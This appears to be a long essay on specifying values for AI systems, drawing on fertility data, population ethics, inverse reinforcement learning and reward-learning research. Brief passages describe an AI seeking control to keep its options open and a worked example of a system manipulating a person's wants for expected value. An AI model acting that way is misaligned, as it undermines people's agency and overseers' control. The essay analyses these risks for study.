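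According to Ramsden and Adams, popular accounts reduced Calhoun's work to the claim that crowding causes madness. Researchers who then looked for the same effect in human cities got inconsistent results, and some found that denser places had fewer problems. Calhoun did not think humanity was doomed, and he spent much of his later career trying to design pens in which crowded animals would cooperate. But he also expressed the warning about abundance that some people now find in his work. He called his pens utopias, and in a 1971 interview he said, "If we try to make everyone totally happy, we'll destroy mankind."

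Universe 25 can illustrate a danger to people but can't measure it. Calhoun supplied everything on his list of the mice's needs, but the list may have left out something they required, such as somewhere to go. The town's four scores could also leave out something people need. The experiment did not isolate the effect of being well fed, even on mice, so it gives no reason to think that well-fed people will stop having children. Unlike the mice, people can also move away, use contraception, and explain why they have the families they have.

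### Wanted children and actual children

Births per woman worldwide fell from around five in the 1950s and 1960s to just above two in 2024 and are projected to fall to 1.8 by 2100, according to DevelopmentAid's *Young people value partnership and parenthood but barriers block their dreams* (2026). In 55% of countries and areas, the figure is already below 2.1, the level at which a population with low mortality and no migration replaces itself.

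The United Nations Population Fund (UNFPA) thinks people are having fewer children than they would like. Its main evidence is a survey of about 14,000 adults in 14 countries, which it published in *State of world population 2025* (2025). Respondents most often wanted two children. According to the People's Archive of Rural India's summary of the results, *State of World Population 2025* (2025), 11% of adults of reproductive age expected to have fewer children than they wanted, and 7% expected to have more.

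Money was the most common obstacle in UNFPA's survey, where 39% of people said financial limits had affected or would affect their ability to have the family they wanted. UNFPA's *The fertility fallacy* (2025) also counts worries about housing, childcare and insecure work, which raises the share to more than half. About a fifth said that wars, pandemics, politics or climate change would probably lead them to have fewer children. Al Jazeera's *Money not infertility, UN report says* reports that only 12% mentioned infertility or difficulty conceiving.

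A larger UNFPA survey in 2026 covered more than 108,000 internet users aged 18 to 39 in 73 countries and territories. Nearly 80% considered a partner an important precondition for having a child. About a quarter of those aged 25 to 39 wanted a partner but were single and not dating. The lack of a partner is another obstacle that a housing record would not show, and larger flats would not remove it.

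The survey supports a more modest conclusion than that of Natalia Kanem, UNFPA's director at the time of the 2025 report, who said that the issue was "lack of choice, not desire". Suppose everyone who expected to miss their wanted number would miss it by one child. If they all had the number they wanted instead, the 11% who expected too few would have one more and the 7% who expected too many would have one fewer, so the average would rise by only 0.04 children per person. Even if those expecting too few would miss by two, the rise would be 0.15. Unmet wishes on this scale matter to the people who have them, but they cannot explain much of a fall from five children to two.

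People may be too optimistic about having the children they want, though. In the 2026 survey, 79% of childless men and 72% of childless women aged 35 to 39 still wanted to become parents, and many of the women have little time left to conceive. A survey of what people expect at 25 will therefore miss some of the disappointment they feel at 45.

The economists Melissa Kearney, Phillip Levine and Luke Pardue offered a different explanation in *The Puzzle of Falling US Birth Rates since the Great Recession* (2022). They compared American states and found that changes in things like childcare costs, rents and access to contraception explained little of the decline in births after 2007. They suggested that younger generations had different priorities for work, leisure and parenthood. This is partly an argument by elimination, because they had no direct measure of priorities over the whole period.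 Sweden provides some support for their explanation. Its birth rates are low even though parents get 480 days of paid leave per child and just 19% of Swedes in UNFPA's survey cited money as an obstacle, compared with about three in five South Koreans.

The two explanations are hard to separate because a wish for children always comes with conditions. A woman who says she can't afford a child may mean that she can't have one and keep her job, her flat near work and some free evenings. Her grandmother might have had three children on less. Someone who takes the grandmother's standards as normal will say the woman's priorities have changed, while the woman may say, just as truthfully, that she wants a child and can't have one. Whichever description is right, the council needs to know what she would do with a second bedroom, and it could build a few larger flats and see who moves in.

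Any measure of the gap should also include children people did not want to have. One in three people in the 2025 survey said that they or their partner had experienced an unintended pregnancy, and nearly one in five had felt pressure to have children against their wishes. Population Connection, a campaign group concerned about population growth, objects in *The “real fertility crisis”?* that news coverage of the report ignored these findings and reported only the shortfall in births.

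### When births are the target

A government that only wants more births can get them for a while by taking away people's choice. In October 1966 Romania's communist government issued Decree 770, which banned abortion for most women, with exceptions for those over 45, those who already had four children and a few other cases. Abortion had been legal for nine years and was the country's main method of birth control, and modern contraceptives were hard to get.

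Births nearly doubled, from about 274,000 in 1966 to about 528,000 in 1967, and the fertility rate rose from 1.9 children per woman to 3.7. Women then turned to illegal abortions and smuggled contraceptives, and the rate fell to about two by the early 1980s. The government responded with stricter enforcement, including gynaecological examinations at workplaces to detect pregnancies.

Meanwhile, deaths from pregnancy and childbirth rose from about 86 per 100,000 live births in 1966 to about 170 in 1989. Most of these later deaths followed unsafe abortions, which killed around 10,000 women while the policy was in force. Parents left many children they couldn't raise in overcrowded state institutions. After the regime fell in December 1989, the new government lifted the ban almost immediately, and the maternal death rate halved within a year.

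The ban's effect on children is harder to see from averages. The economist Cristian Pop-Eleches found in 2006 that children born just after the ban did better at school and work, on average, than those born just before it. Educated women in cities had used abortion most, so they had a larger share of the children born after the ban. When he compared children from similar backgrounds, those born after the ban did worse. A government that checked only the averages could have concluded that the ban was good for children.

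Decree 770 shows that a birth count ignores whether the child was wanted. The count rises by one whether a couple longed for a child or a frightened woman couldn't find a doctor to end her pregnancy. A system that maximized the count would have no reason to prefer the first case, and would frighten women if that were cheaper than building flats. UNFPA warns that restrictions can also backfire, because people who feel that a government is undermining their reproductive rights become less willing to have children. Decree 770 was an extreme policy by a dictatorship, however, and doesn't show that paid leave or larger flats do harm.

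### Four ways to specify the value

A designer who wants to include reproduction without counting births could aim to help people have the number of children they want, including none. The council would ask residents how many children they hoped for and try to reduce the gap between that number and the number they have, whether they have more or fewer than they hoped. By this measure, Decree 770 would have been a failure from the first month. The aim also respects reproductive autonomy, the right to decide whether, when and with whom to have children.

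But a system can close the gap between wishes and results by changing the wishes. After ten years of small flats and good entertainment, residents might come to believe that they had never wanted children, and the measured gap would shrink to zero. The council could guard against this by recording wishes before the system starts to affect them, although people's wishes also change naturally as they age. This objective also does nothing for future people unless someone already alive wants them.

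The council could instead keep the option of having children open without asking who wants to use it. Like empowerment, the score would depend on what people can do, so persuading them to want less would not improve it. The score would have to account for age, because a flat that becomes available when a woman is 50 does not restore the option she had at 30. The option also depends on other people, since a town with only three children may have no school or midwife, which makes it much harder for anyone to have another child there. Every resident could have a large enough flat even as the town lost most of what makes raising a child there practical.

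A third specification treats the continuation of humanity, or of a community, as valuable in itself. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler imagines that everyone becomes infertile but nobody dies early. He thinks many people would then doubt the point of what they were doing, from cancer research to writing novels. If he is right, people already depend on a next generation for much of the meaning in their lives. His evidence is a thought experiment, however, and some people would presumably still find their activities worthwhile.

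Valuing human continuation is different from valuing each additional birth. If every woman had 1.8 children where 2.1 would replace the population, each generation would be about 14% smaller than the last. After ten generations, or roughly three centuries, about a fifth of the population would remain. In a world of over eight billion people, that is more than 1.5 billion, which is far from extinction. An objective for human continuation could therefore include a term that has great weight near some minimum population and none above it. Such a term would give a system no reason today to pressure anybody into having a child. A small community losing the last speakers of its language is much closer to its minimum, so the same term could lead a system to put heavy pressure on a few young people there. A designer would need a separate limit on what the system may do to them.

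The remaining possibility is to stay neutral about births, which appeals to people who think the state should not take a view and to those who think more people would be bad for the planet. Antinatalists go further and hold that bringing anyone into existence is wrong, or at least regrettable. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), the philosopher David Benatar argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody exists to miss it. He concludes that a new life brings harm that never existing would have avoided, and that its pleasures are no advantage over never existing.

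Most people are glad to be alive, which seems a powerful objection to antinatalism, but Benatar replies that they judge their lives too favourably. Others reject his asymmetry, arguing that if the absence of pain can be good even when no one exists to benefit, the absence of joy can be bad in the same way. The designers of an objective can give antinatalists some protection without settling this dispute. The objective should not treat a person who wants no children as a problem for the system to fix. Benatar's conclusion that people ought not to have children also does not by itself justify stopping them by force.

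Leaving births out of the objective is also not enough for neutrality. The town's system built flats too small for children because its objective did not include them. To be neutral in practice, the council would have to notice when its policies raise or lower the number of births and offset the effect. That requires an estimate of how many births there would have been without the system, and nobody can observe that baseline when the system runs all the housing.

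### How should an objective rank populations?

The first two specifications do not rank populations of different sizes, but a system that plans housing or allocates medical care over decades will affect how many people live and how well they live. Population ethics, a branch of philosophy, studies how to compare such outcomes. In its standard puzzles, each life has a level of welfare, and zero means a life that is neither worth living nor worth avoiding.

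The obvious objective is total welfare. Suppose the town has 10,000 people at a welfare level of 90, for a total of 900,000. A million people at level 1, with lives barely worth living, would have a total of a million, so by this measure the larger population is better. However happy a population is, some larger population with lives barely worth living will have a higher total. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

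Maximizing average welfare avoids that result but leads to a worse one. If 10,000 new people join the town at level 50, with good lives, the average falls from 90 to 70. If 100 people join at level −100, in constant agony, the average falls only to about 88. An objective that maximized the average would rank adding the people in agony above adding the people with good lives. The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius called a closely related result the sadistic conclusion.

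Many people would rather say that adding a person is neither good nor bad in itself. This is hard to maintain for a couple who could have no child, a child at wellbeing level 50, or the same child at level 80. If both ways of having the child are exactly as good as having none, they must be as good as each other, and they plainly aren't. A defender of neutrality can reply that having the child and having none cannot be ranked against each other, not even as equally good. Accepting this reply means giving up on an objective that ranks every outcome.

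Arrhenius proved that no formula can avoid all of these problems. Eckersley (2019) informally explains two of Arrhenius's results in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*. The simpler one uses four conditions that each sound reasonable but conflict when applied to the following populations.

| Population | People | Welfare level |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 100 |
| B | 10,000, plus 1,000,000 others | 101 for the first group, 1 for the others |
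| C | 1,010,000 | 2 |
| D | 1,010,000 | 3 |

Moving from A to B makes everyone in the original town happier and adds a million lives worth living. The first condition says that such a change doesn't make things worse, so B is at least as good as A. The second condition, a preference for equality, says that if enough people are badly off, bringing everyone to a level slightly above the worst off doesn't make things worse. C has the same number of people as B, a higher total and average, and perfect equality, so it is at least as good as B. The third condition says that if two populations are the same size and each is perfectly equal, the one where everyone is happier is better. D is therefore better than C, and so better than A.

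The fourth condition is that some population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low welfare. If A is such a population, it is at least as good as D, which contradicts the previous steps. Choosing a larger or happier population for A does not remove the contradiction, because the same steps lead to a larger D. Any complete ranking must therefore break at least one of the four conditions.

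Arrhenius's other theorem gives a longer list of ways to fail. A complete ranking must accept the repugnant conclusion, the sadistic conclusion or at least one of four others:

- For any population of equally happy people, some population of the same size is better despite being less equal and having lower total and average welfare.
- One population can be better than another of the same size even though every person in it is less happy than their counterpart.
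- Adding a group of people can be bad even when adding a larger and worse-off group would be good.
- No number of new, wonderful lives can make up for pushing one person from a life barely worth living to one slightly below that.

Some philosophers accept one of these conclusions. In 2021, 29 philosophers and economists published a joint article arguing that a theory of population can be acceptable even if it implies the repugnant conclusion, though they disagreed about whether that conclusion is true. Eckersley, a computer scientist, thinks it would be irresponsible to build one of these answers into a powerful system while such disagreement lasts. He also doubts that learning the objective from people would help. If people find all four conditions compelling, their answers to a series of paired choices will be circular, and a system that turns those answers into a complete ranking has to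 overrule some of them.

Eckersley proposes that the objective should carry uncertainty instead. One way is a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. Eckersley proves that at least two comparisons in the circle must stay undecided, because if only one does, the others link its two ends and so decide it. The other way is to assign probabilities, so that a system might be 70% confident that one outcome is better. Any complete ranking breaks at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of breaking each one must add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be a quarter or more. For a circle of n conditions, that bound is 1/n.

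From this a designer can learn how unsure the system should be, but not what it should do. Eckersley suggests that the system might ask for human supervision unless one action is clearly more likely to be best, or choose at random among those likely enough to be good. He also conjectures that powerful systems with uncertain objectives would be less inclined to disempower people, because they would have less reason to put their own judgment first. He offers no proof, and an uncertain system might still seek control to keep its options open.

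A partial ranking can also lead a system to a plainly bad result through steps that each look permissible. Suppose the council plans good family flats, in which a couple would raise a child at level 80. The system cancels the plan because it can't rank having the child against having no child. A year later it approves cheap, damp flats, in which the couple would raise the child at level 50, because it can't rank that against having no child. The system has replaced level 80 with level 50, though it ranked neither decision below its alternative. To avoid this, it would have to keep track of the options it had rejected.

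Asking the residents to decide has its own problem. Eckersley notes that pooling the preferences of existing people may already commit a system to one side in population ethics, and he refers to economists' work on the "dictatorship of the present". Waiting does not avoid the choice either. If the system keeps building small flats while the council deliberates, residents now in their twenties will be past having children before the council decides.

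## Inferring unstated values from what people do

The way people live reveals many values they never state. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover those values by searching for a reward function that would explain a person's behaviour. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning in 2000.

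Most versions assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they tend to pick the more rewarding option but with some random error. The probability that someone picks option a is

P(a) = e^(βR(a)) / Σ e^(βR(b))

where R is the reward of an option and the sum runs over all the options b. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always choosing the best option.

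Suppose that, before the town's baker gave up, a neighbour could take the free delivered loaf or walk to the baker's for one, and that she walked on 8 mornings out of 10. With two options, the formula makes β times the difference in reward equal to the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. The baker's loaf is therefore worth 1.39 more to her than the delivered one if β is 1, but only 0.69 more if β is 2. Her choices determine only the product of β and the difference in reward, so an observer has to assume how reliably she picks the option she values more before working out how much more she values it.

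### When the model lacks the feature people value

The neighbour actually walks over for the conversation. If the system models bread only by its salt content, and the baker's loaf contains a gram more, the method will estimate that she values salt at 1.39 per gram. The system could then deliver a loaf with a gram more salt than the baker's and predict that she will take it on 8 mornings out of 10.

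More data would not correct this. If the pattern stays the same, the standard error falls from about 0.79 after 10 mornings to about 0.08 after 1,000, so the estimate becomes ten times as precise but still attributes to her a preference she doesn't have.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes the same error in a household robot. A person keeps pushing the robot's arm down because she wants it to carry cups close to the table. The robot has no feature for height above the table, so it attributes her pushes to whichever known features fit best. Tracking uncertainty does not solve the problem, because the usual methods compare the available explanations with one another without checking whether any is right.

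### Treating a written objective as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), one of the first methods to address omissions, applied the inverse approach to the designers. Its premise is that designers write a reward function with particular situations in mind. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She does not mention lava because there is none where she tests the robot. When the robot later meets lava, a literal reading of her reward function gives it no reason to go around.

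Their method treats the written function as evidence about the intended one. It assumes that

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ e^(β w*·φ̃)

Here w̃ stands for the weights Alice wrote and w* for the weights she intended. φ̃ is the average of each feature, such as time spent on grass, when a robot follows w̃ in the setting she had in mind. Alice is therefore more likely to write a function that produces behaviour serving her real aims in that setting. The robot uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from w̃ to a probability for every possible w*. Since that setting had no lava, every weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour, so the function she wrote gives the robot no evidence about which lava weight she intended.

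The robot then plans cautiously by sampling possible reward functions and choosing the route with the best worst-case reward across the sample. The town's system could do the same. Suppose the parks committee met every month under every policy the council considered when it wrote the score. The score would then be compatible with a weight of 5, 0 or −5 on having a committee. Turning the committee's room into a clinic would raise the score by 2. A system that took the score literally would do so, but a cautious one would keep the committee because losing it could mean a loss of 5.

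This result depends on comparing each plan with the present. If the system instead compared each plan with a town that had no committee, keeping the committee would have a worst case of −5 and closing it would be worth 2, so the system would close it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points for their robot and found that the average features of the design setting worked best, but they expect the right choice to vary.

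They tested the method on maps divided into squares. The design maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while 5% of the squares on the test maps were lava. The cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward function literally. In another version, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other, and the cautious robot tended to head for the real target, where both sensors agreed. The hardest versions had no lava feature, only 50 raw measurements per square. The method still helped, but both robots did much worse when the reward depended on a classifier. The classifier had learned only about dirt, grass and targets, so it could mistake lava for a target.

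A cautious robot avoids even unfamiliar things that people would like. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. Similarly, a town that followed the method strictly might never build its first library. The method also fails if none of the reward functions it considers is close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will need to use their uncertainty to ask designers further questions.

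### Reading preferences from the state of the world

The way residents have arranged their town is also evidence of what they want. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, point out that people have usually been acting in a place for a long time before a robot arrives, so its condition already reflects their preferences. Such evidence is especially useful for learning what people take for granted.

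If the shortest route down a hallway would knock over a vase, someone who did not care about the vase might take that route half the time. The vase would then have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving ten trips. If she cared and slipped only once in a hundred trips, the chance would be about 90%. An intact vase is therefore about 900 times more likely if she cares, so a robot that finds it intact has strong evidence that she does, even if it has never seen her walk anywhere. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the similar example of a carpet without footprints next to a paved path.

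The algorithm does this calculation for every feature at once. For each candidate reward function, it simulates the ways a noisily rational person could have acted in the past and adds up the probabilities of those that lead to the present state. It then selects the reward function that makes the present state most likely. The robot follows a weighted sum of this inferred reward and its written instructions.

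Shah and colleagues compared the algorithm with a robot that followed its instructions literally and with two simpler safeguards. One penalized any change to the features of the starting state, and the other penalized actions that made other states harder to reach.

| Test | Literal instructions | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost options | Inferred from the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross a room without breaking a vase | Fails | Works | Works | Works |
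| Avoid breaking a moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Works | Works |
| Harvest apples without being told to | Fails | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Keep the train supplied with batteries, as instructed | Works | Works if the penalty is small | Works if the penalty is small | Works |
| Keep the train supplied without being told to | Fails | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Avoid a vase far from Alice's usual route | Fails | Works | Works | Fails |

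The robot with a penalty for change broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. The algorithm did better because only the train's being intact, not its changing position, helped explain the present state. In the apple test, the robot inferred from just two apples in a basket that Alice wanted more picked.

The last test shows what the method misses. Alice had no reason to go near the distant vase, so the unbroken vase was no evidence that she cared about it. The robot avoided the vase when it didn't know where she had started, because some of her possible routes passed close to it. Results also depend on how long the robot assumes she has been active. If it assumes too long a period, it still learns what to avoid but may conclude that she doesn't want apples, because she picked only two in that time.

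In the town, the parks committee's minute book would be strong evidence that people value having a say, because they would not otherwise keep attending meetings for twenty years. The town's children are harder to interpret. Shah and colleagues note that people want oxygen in the air, but the method would not infer this because people did not put it there. The next generation is a partly similar case, because couples have children for their own reasons and perhaps nobody has ever acted to keep the town populated. The school and the playground show that people wanted children, but not that anyone wanted the town to continue.

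The state of a place also reflects things its residents never chose. A footpath may end at a fence because a landowner was powerful, and a house may be cold because its owner was poor. An algorithm that treats every lasting feature as a preference would keep the fence up and the house cold. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the inferred reward will usually favour the status quo and so conflict with instructions to change something.

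Their tests took place in small grid worlds with hand-written features and known rules. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) removed some of these restrictions by training neural networks to summarize states and simulate backwards from them. In simulations of moving bodies, its algorithm could reproduce a particular skill after seeing a single state from someone performing it. A town is much harder because nobody can simulate its past in any detail.

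### Noticing that a feature is missing

The methods described so far can protect an omitted value only if it shows up somewhere in the data. Another approach is to detect that something is missing and ask about it. In their 2020 paper, Bobu and colleagues estimate β from a person's behaviour instead of fixing it in advance. If her behaviour looks close to random under every reward function the robot can represent, she is probably responding to something the robot has no feature for, so a low estimate of β serves as a warning that a feature is missing.

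When someone pushes the arm, the robot calculates the smallest push that would have changed its known features in the same way. Its confidence that those features explain the push is inversely proportional to the difference between the squares of the two forces. If a person pushes with a force of 5 and the smallest sufficient force was 4.9, the difference is about 1, and the known features explain the push well. If a force of 1 would have been enough, the difference is 24, and the person was probably using the extra force for something else.

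*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) added a way to teach the robot what it is missing, and *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) developed and tested it further. When confidence falls below a threshold, the robot asks for feature traces. For example, to teach it not to carry coffee over a laptop, the person places the arm directly above the laptop and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance, then repeats this in several directions.

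The robot assumes only that the feature decreases along each trace, so she never has to give a number. Every earlier position should score higher than every later one, which gives 465 comparisons for a trace with 31 positions. A neural network learns the feature from these comparisons, using the same formula that describes a noisy choice between two options. Training also makes the feature start at the same high value and end at the same low value on every trace. The robot then adds the new feature to its list and returns to the push it could not explain.

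On a real robot arm, an expert could teach simple features with as few as four traces. The researchers then gave the robot tasks that depended on two features, hid one of them, and compared the method with a neural network that learned a reward from full demonstrations. Their method came closer to the true reward at every amount of data tested. It kept this advantage when 12 volunteers taught the missing feature by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse, even though the network learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm. When the robot had to learn all its features, the volunteers' teaching was too noisy to give a reliable advantage.

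These volunteers were mostly young men with technical backgrounds. The researchers told them which features to teach, so the study did not test whether people can teach a feature they noticed only because its absence annoyed them. Bobu and colleagues also suggest that a feature such as comfort may be too abstract for anyone to know how to teach it. A person can move a robot's arm away from a laptop, but it is unclear what movement would show a life becoming less meaningful.

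A more basic problem is that the warning fails when a wrong explanation fits the behaviour well. In the bread example, salt accounts perfectly for a neighbour who chooses the baker's loaf 8 times out of 10, so confidence would be high and the system would not ask her anything. The error would show only if the system delivered the saltier loaf and she kept walking to the baker's. Bobu and colleagues recognized this weakness in 2020 and expect it to get worse as models become more flexible, because a flexible model can fit almost any single action.

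### More recent methods

Later researchers have questioned whether people should teach features separately. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) presents a method that starts without preset features. It outperformed the feature-trace method whenever at least one feature was missing, even though the simulated teacher supplied ten demonstrations of each missing feature. But the simulated teacher knew the correct reward, so the comparison does not show which method would suit a human teacher.

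Another difficulty is that a single push on the robot's arm changes many things. Pushing the arm away from a laptop may also raise the arm and bring it nearer the person's face. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) proposes that people move the objects instead and leave the robot's motion as it is. If the person slides the laptop out of the way, only the laptop can explain the correction.

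*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that looks for features the demonstrations hardly covered, perhaps because they were awkward to demonstrate. It names them to the user in ordinary language and asks for more examples. In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, this recovered the intended reward significantly better than asking for random demonstrations or passively collecting more. But the robot can name only features already in its vocabulary, so the method addresses values that people demonstrated poorly and may miss those the designers never thought of.

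Language models can extend the vocabulary of features. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024), Andi Peng and colleagues use a language model to propose features that might explain a demonstration, then use inverse reinforcement learning to assign them weights. If the known features still explain the behaviour badly, the language model proposes more. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about why people visit bakers, so one could easily suggest conversation as a feature. But the system would add that feature only if salt failed to explain the data, and it would then need a way to measure whether a conversation was good.

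### Different rewards behind the same behaviour

Even with the right features and unlimited data, behaviour may not determine a reward function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which reward functions each type of data cannot tell apart, and when the differences between them matter for a particular use. For instance, doubling every reward does not change the best plan, so a planner need not know the scale. Other ambiguities are harmless only while the world works as it did when the data were collected.

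Suppose a resident takes a bus that is equally likely to stop at the market or the library. Under one possible reward function, a trip to the library is worth 6 to her and a trip to the market is worth 4. Under another, the library is worth 0 and the market 10. The ride is worth 5 on average in both cases, so she would take the bus equally often, and no number of observed rides could show which function is right. If the system reroutes the bus so that it always stops at the library, the ride is worth 6 under the first function and nothing under the second.

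This matters for a system that redesigns a town, because it is meant to change how actions lead to results. Watching the resident on a different route, or asking her where she hopes to end up, would settle the question. Skalse and colleagues' framework can help designers choose data that remove the ambiguities relevant to their plans, if they know which changes the system will make.

### When people may be irrational

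The methods above assume that people roughly pursue what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn without that assumption. They explain a person's behaviour with a reward function R, which describes what she wants, and a planner p, which includes all her biases and limitations and turns those wants into actions.

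Suppose a man stays at the office two hours longer than he has to every evening. He may be fully rational and like being there, so that his reward function, R, rewards staying. He may be perfectly anti-rational, with the reward function −R, hating the office and always choosing what he hates most. Or he may have no preferences and a planner that keeps him at his desk regardless. All three explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the man would do in all possible circumstances, so further watching cannot help.

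When many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce an explanation. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the man's behaviour. The three above contain very little else, so they are close to the shortest possible. An explanation that people would find reasonable, such as that he wants to go home but can't refuse his boss, also has to specify his biases, which are complicated. For instance, an irrelevant number can affect how much people are willing to pay, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

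The absurd explanations are provably short in a programming language where a few basic operations are easy to write. The claim that every reasonable explanation is longer is a conjecture supported by examples. Even if the conjecture is wrong, simplicity could not separate a reasonable explanation from the version with both the planner and the reward function reversed. The reversal barely lengthens the program but turns everything the man wants into something he wants to avoid.

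A natural reply is that people can start with a few modest assumptions about human psychology, and that these should be enough because they constantly judge what others want and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept much of this and hope that minimal assumptions combined with enough data will work. They argue only that the assumptions cannot come from watching behaviour.

Rohin Shah, Noah Gundotra and colleagues tested one version of this reply in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). They trained a neural network to learn how simulated people planned, including their biases, while also inferring what those people wanted. This sometimes gave better results than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, which reduced performance by much more than learning the biases improved it.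 They concluded that systems will need to combine learning with existing knowledge of human biases.

Knowing people's biases helps an observer infer what they value in some cases. A woman who prefers £10 today to £11 tomorrow may also prefer £11 in 31 days to £10 in 30. Both choices make sense if any delay, short or long, multiplies a reward's value to her by 0.8. Tomorrow's £11 is then worth £8.80 to her, which is less than £10 today. When both rewards are a month or so away, both are multiplied by 0.8, so she prefers the larger one. An observer who treats her impatience as a bias will infer that she would rather wait for the £11, and she would probably agree.

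The same assumption gives a worse answer in another case. Suppose she plans all week to spend Saturday finishing a report, then spends it playing with her daughter. Because an immediate reward again displaced an earlier plan, the observer would conclude that she really wanted to finish the report, but she may think the plan was the mistake. Deciding which choice was the lapse requires a view about what matters in her life. Modest assumptions can therefore rule out the idea that people want the opposite of everything they pursue, but they do not settle cases involving meaning, where people disagree about what counts as a bias.

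Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking at how people reach their decisions. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to stay in the hand. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to him, want him to win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. The two rewards are exact opposites, but the steps in her reasoning would show which one she has. An observer would still have to know what those steps meant, and nobody can yet read a person's reasoning from her brain in this way.

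They also point out a risk to agency. Suppose a system could manipulate a woman into wanting something very easy to provide. The system assigns a 1% probability to her new behaviour showing what she really wants, in which case satisfying that want would be worth 1,000. Otherwise, the result would be worth nothing. Manipulating her then has an expected value of 10. If leaving her alone is worth 5, the system will manipulate her, even though it assigns a 99% probability to this being against her wishes.

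### Acting against one's own wishes

Irrational behaviour also misleads systems that only rank posts. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a person using a platform as two systems, an impulsive one that reacts to whatever is on the screen and another that considers whether continuing is worth the time. In the model, the platform aims to make users better off but observes only their engagement, which mixes the decisions of both systems.

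A simplified example shows how this can go wrong. Each night a woman opens an app to read a message from a friend, which is worth 10 to her. Every further post she reads leaves her 1 worse off than going to sleep would. After each item, there is a probability p that she reads the next one before she can decide to stop. She therefore reads an average of p/(1 − p) unwanted posts a night.

| Probability p | Unwanted posts per visit | Value of the visit to her |
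|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 19 | −9 |

As the platform makes its posts harder to resist, she stays longer and gets less from each visit. At 0.95 the visits are no longer worth making, so she deletes the app. Her engagement drops from its highest level to zero, with no earlier decline to warn the platform. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users also quit suddenly after steadily increasing their use.

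More engagement can be a good sign. A user shown a second message from a friend would stay longer and be glad of it. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the effect on users depends on how the content changes, and they describe when raising engagement fails to help. A platform would therefore need to know why people stay, which it cannot learn by counting minutes.

Smitha Milli and colleagues found some evidence of this gap when they audited Twitter's ranking algorithm in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected the posts Twitter had selected for each user, along with the latest posts from the accounts that user followed. Users then said how each post made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

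Among political posts, 62% of those the algorithm selected expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% were hostile to the other political side, compared with 38%. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall but did not prefer its political posts. This is consistent with people reacting to political posts they would rather not have seen. Facebook's points system similarly rewarded angry comments.

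In the same audit, Elon Musk's posts appeared among the first ten in a feed 1,236 more times under the algorithm's ranking than in chronological order. No other account gained more than 144 appearances. Reuters lost 518 and the *New York Times* lost 394. These figures are weaker evidence about engagement because Twitter's engineers had deliberately boosted Musk's posts, according to a report that month in the newsletter *Platformer*, and because news agencies post so often that they fill a chronological feed.

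Milli and colleagues also ranked the same posts by what users said they wanted. The resulting feeds contained less anger and hostility, but also fewer posts from the other political side, which could leave people hearing mainly from those who agree with them. A user who asks for a calmer feed may not have considered this, and may or may not mind once she does.

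## Asking people what they value

A platform could tell a user who wants a calmer feed that it would contain fewer posts from the other political side, then ask whether she still wants it. Her answer would settle in seconds a question that months of clicks might not, but somebody has to think of asking it. Economists who had people choose between hypothetical options could estimate weights only for the 136 aspects of well-being on their list. An interviewer can go beyond a fixed list because each answer can change the next question.

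### Interviews that surface a missing value

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 interview people for five minutes and then predict their decisions in new cases. Depending on the interview, GPT-4 asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or invented borderline cases for people to judge. For comparison, some of the 388 participants used simpler methods instead. Each participant dealt with one of three subjects: which articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept.

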